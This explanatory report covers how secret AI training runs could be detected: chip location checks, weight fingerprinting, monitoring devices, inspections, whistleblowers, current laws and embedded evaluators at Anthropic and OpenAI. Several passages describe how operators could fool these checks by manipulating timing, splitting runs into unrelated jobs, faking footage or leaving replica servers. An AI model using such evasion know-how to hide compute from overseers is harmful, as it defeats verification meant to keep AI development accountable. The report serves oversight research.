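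Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the extra work of removing some for inspection could be small. In one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. Removing a chip from a TPU pod could be more disruptive, because Google treats all 64 chips in a cube as unhealthy if one fails. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending a replacement, as Avellar and Grunewald proposed.

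Location checks avoid moving the chip at all. A trusted server sends it a challenge that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside. The time until the answer arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2.

Signals travel through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from it. Measurements from several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

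Researchers have built a basic version of this location check for H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing one. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The method cannot find a chip that is in storage or in transit, and a determined operator might be able to manipulate the timing. It also gives only a chip's rough location, so it cannot distinguish a chip that serves customers from one in the same building that is part of a secret training run.

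The proposed US Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would accept inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

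Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed in December to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which Congress still had to pass. The bill would let authorities find diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter rule in 2027, requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

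### Evidence from the chips

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell whether chips had taken part in an undeclared training run. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the chip's owner would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each fingerprint matched a declared run.

The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on how many the secret run used. If it used 9,216 out of a million chips, a random sample of 324 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the run. If it used only the 72 chips in a GB200 rack, inspectors would need to sample about 41,600 for the same chance (own arithmetic, assuming that every chip in the run holds a readable fingerprint). A larger run is therefore easier to find, regardless of how its chips are divided into pods.

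Another approach is to put a secure device next to each accelerator to observe its work and enforce agreed limits. Researchers call these devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. Baker and colleagues group them with network taps because they read the data that enter and leave a chip. Devices at every chip could monitor traffic that stays inside a pod and help count the operations each chip performed.

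But adding up each chip's operations would not be enough. An Ironwood pod can perform 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip, which is below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty begins to monitor training. The devices would have to show which chips had worked on the same model, and an operator would have a strong reason to disguise parts of one run as unrelated jobs.

The strongest versions of these devices, like those of other taps, would need redesigned hardware. Baker and colleagues thought security features inside the chips could eventually provide more precise evidence, but some suppliers might not be trustworthy and operators might have to replace insecure chips. Neither the devices nor the security features would help with a chip the operator had never declared.

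### Inspectors and insiders

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and most also include challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at short notice. Five include tamper-proof cameras, and only four include devices built into or attached to the chips.

Inspections are popular partly because states can use them now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as currently deployable, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A weekly visit could confirm that a pod still had 144 racks, but it would not show what the pod had done since the last visit.

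Inspectors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald described a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors alleged that the men had smuggled servers to China and left non-working replicas, with labels and serial numbers, in their place for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommended that inspectors check the credentials of visitors and company representatives and make sure the equipment works.

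A verifier could use video instead, either from fixed cameras or from an employee who follows an inspector's instructions. This is cheaper, but operators could fake the footage with AI. Inspections can also miss undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It then began to use a wider range of information about each country.

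The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors much more power than export officials have. It would place American and Chinese inspectors at training sites, where either side could refuse permission for a run above 10²² FLOP. The inspectors could see the training code and data but not take them away. Their continuous presence would make a secret run in a declared pod riskier, but they would still need to understand what the pod was doing.

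Insiders may know more than inspectors could learn in a short visit. Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but thought their effectiveness would depend on the number and loyalty of the people involved. If 100 people knew about a secret run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%; with 20 people, it would be 33% (own example).

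Pod size could affect these odds slightly. A run in one pod might involve fewer network engineers, because there are no links between pods to build and maintain, but the operator would still need researchers to prepare the data and train the model. A government could also threaten or closely watch its staff, which would make each of them less likely to speak and invalidate the assumption that they act independently.

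### Current laws

The main AI laws in Europe and California apply to models and developers, regardless of how many pods a training run uses. According to Rahman's summary, the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An Ironwood pod training in BF16 could pass this threshold in about two weeks. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it.

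California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount that would take one Ironwood pod 136 days in BF16. It requires them to publish how they manage risks, report serious incidents and be truthful in any statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. The law also protects certain employees who report such risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. Unlike a chip register, this register of companies would not help a regulator notice that a developer had another pod.

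All three laws let outsiders learn about models that developers have declared. None lets a regulator monitor the chips continuously, and whether a model crosses a compute threshold is judged largely from the developer's own figures. A company that hid a training run would be breaking the law, but the regulator would probably have to find out from an employee, a leak or a later incident.

### Evaluators inside the companies

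In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access employees have. Later that month, they and other large developers signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent auditors. As Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, this oversight is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see.

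Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The announcement lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive data that Anthropic cannot publish but may share with evaluators. These data could help them work out which runs took place and how much compute each used. However, Anthropic's purpose is to have outsiders assess its safety practices and the risks of its models, not to account for every chip.

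Some of the evaluators are less independent than others. Accenture already has a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that companies should not choose embedded evaluators they do other significant business with.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations for its pilot: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's work is the closest to the subject of hidden training, because it plans to monitor training runs with tools that analyse the inside of a model.

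The pilot's terms are narrower than many researchers expected. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information because of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other observers reached similar conclusions about the pilot.

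NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the access in OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than what chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI accepted them voluntarily.

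Even limited access can reveal things that tests of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is developing a model or using it internally. An evaluator who tests only released models would also have no reason to ask about one the company never released.

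Finding a secret run would take more time and staff than these pilots provide. When METR and another research group investigated OpenAI's July security incident, their three researchers spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

To look for undeclared training, an evaluator would need a complete list of the company's chips, records from the software that assigns jobs to those chips, and permission to question the engineers who run them. A company that controls the evaluator's access could leave a pod off the list. Neither company's arrangement covers Google, the company most likely to fill a whole TPU pod with one training run.
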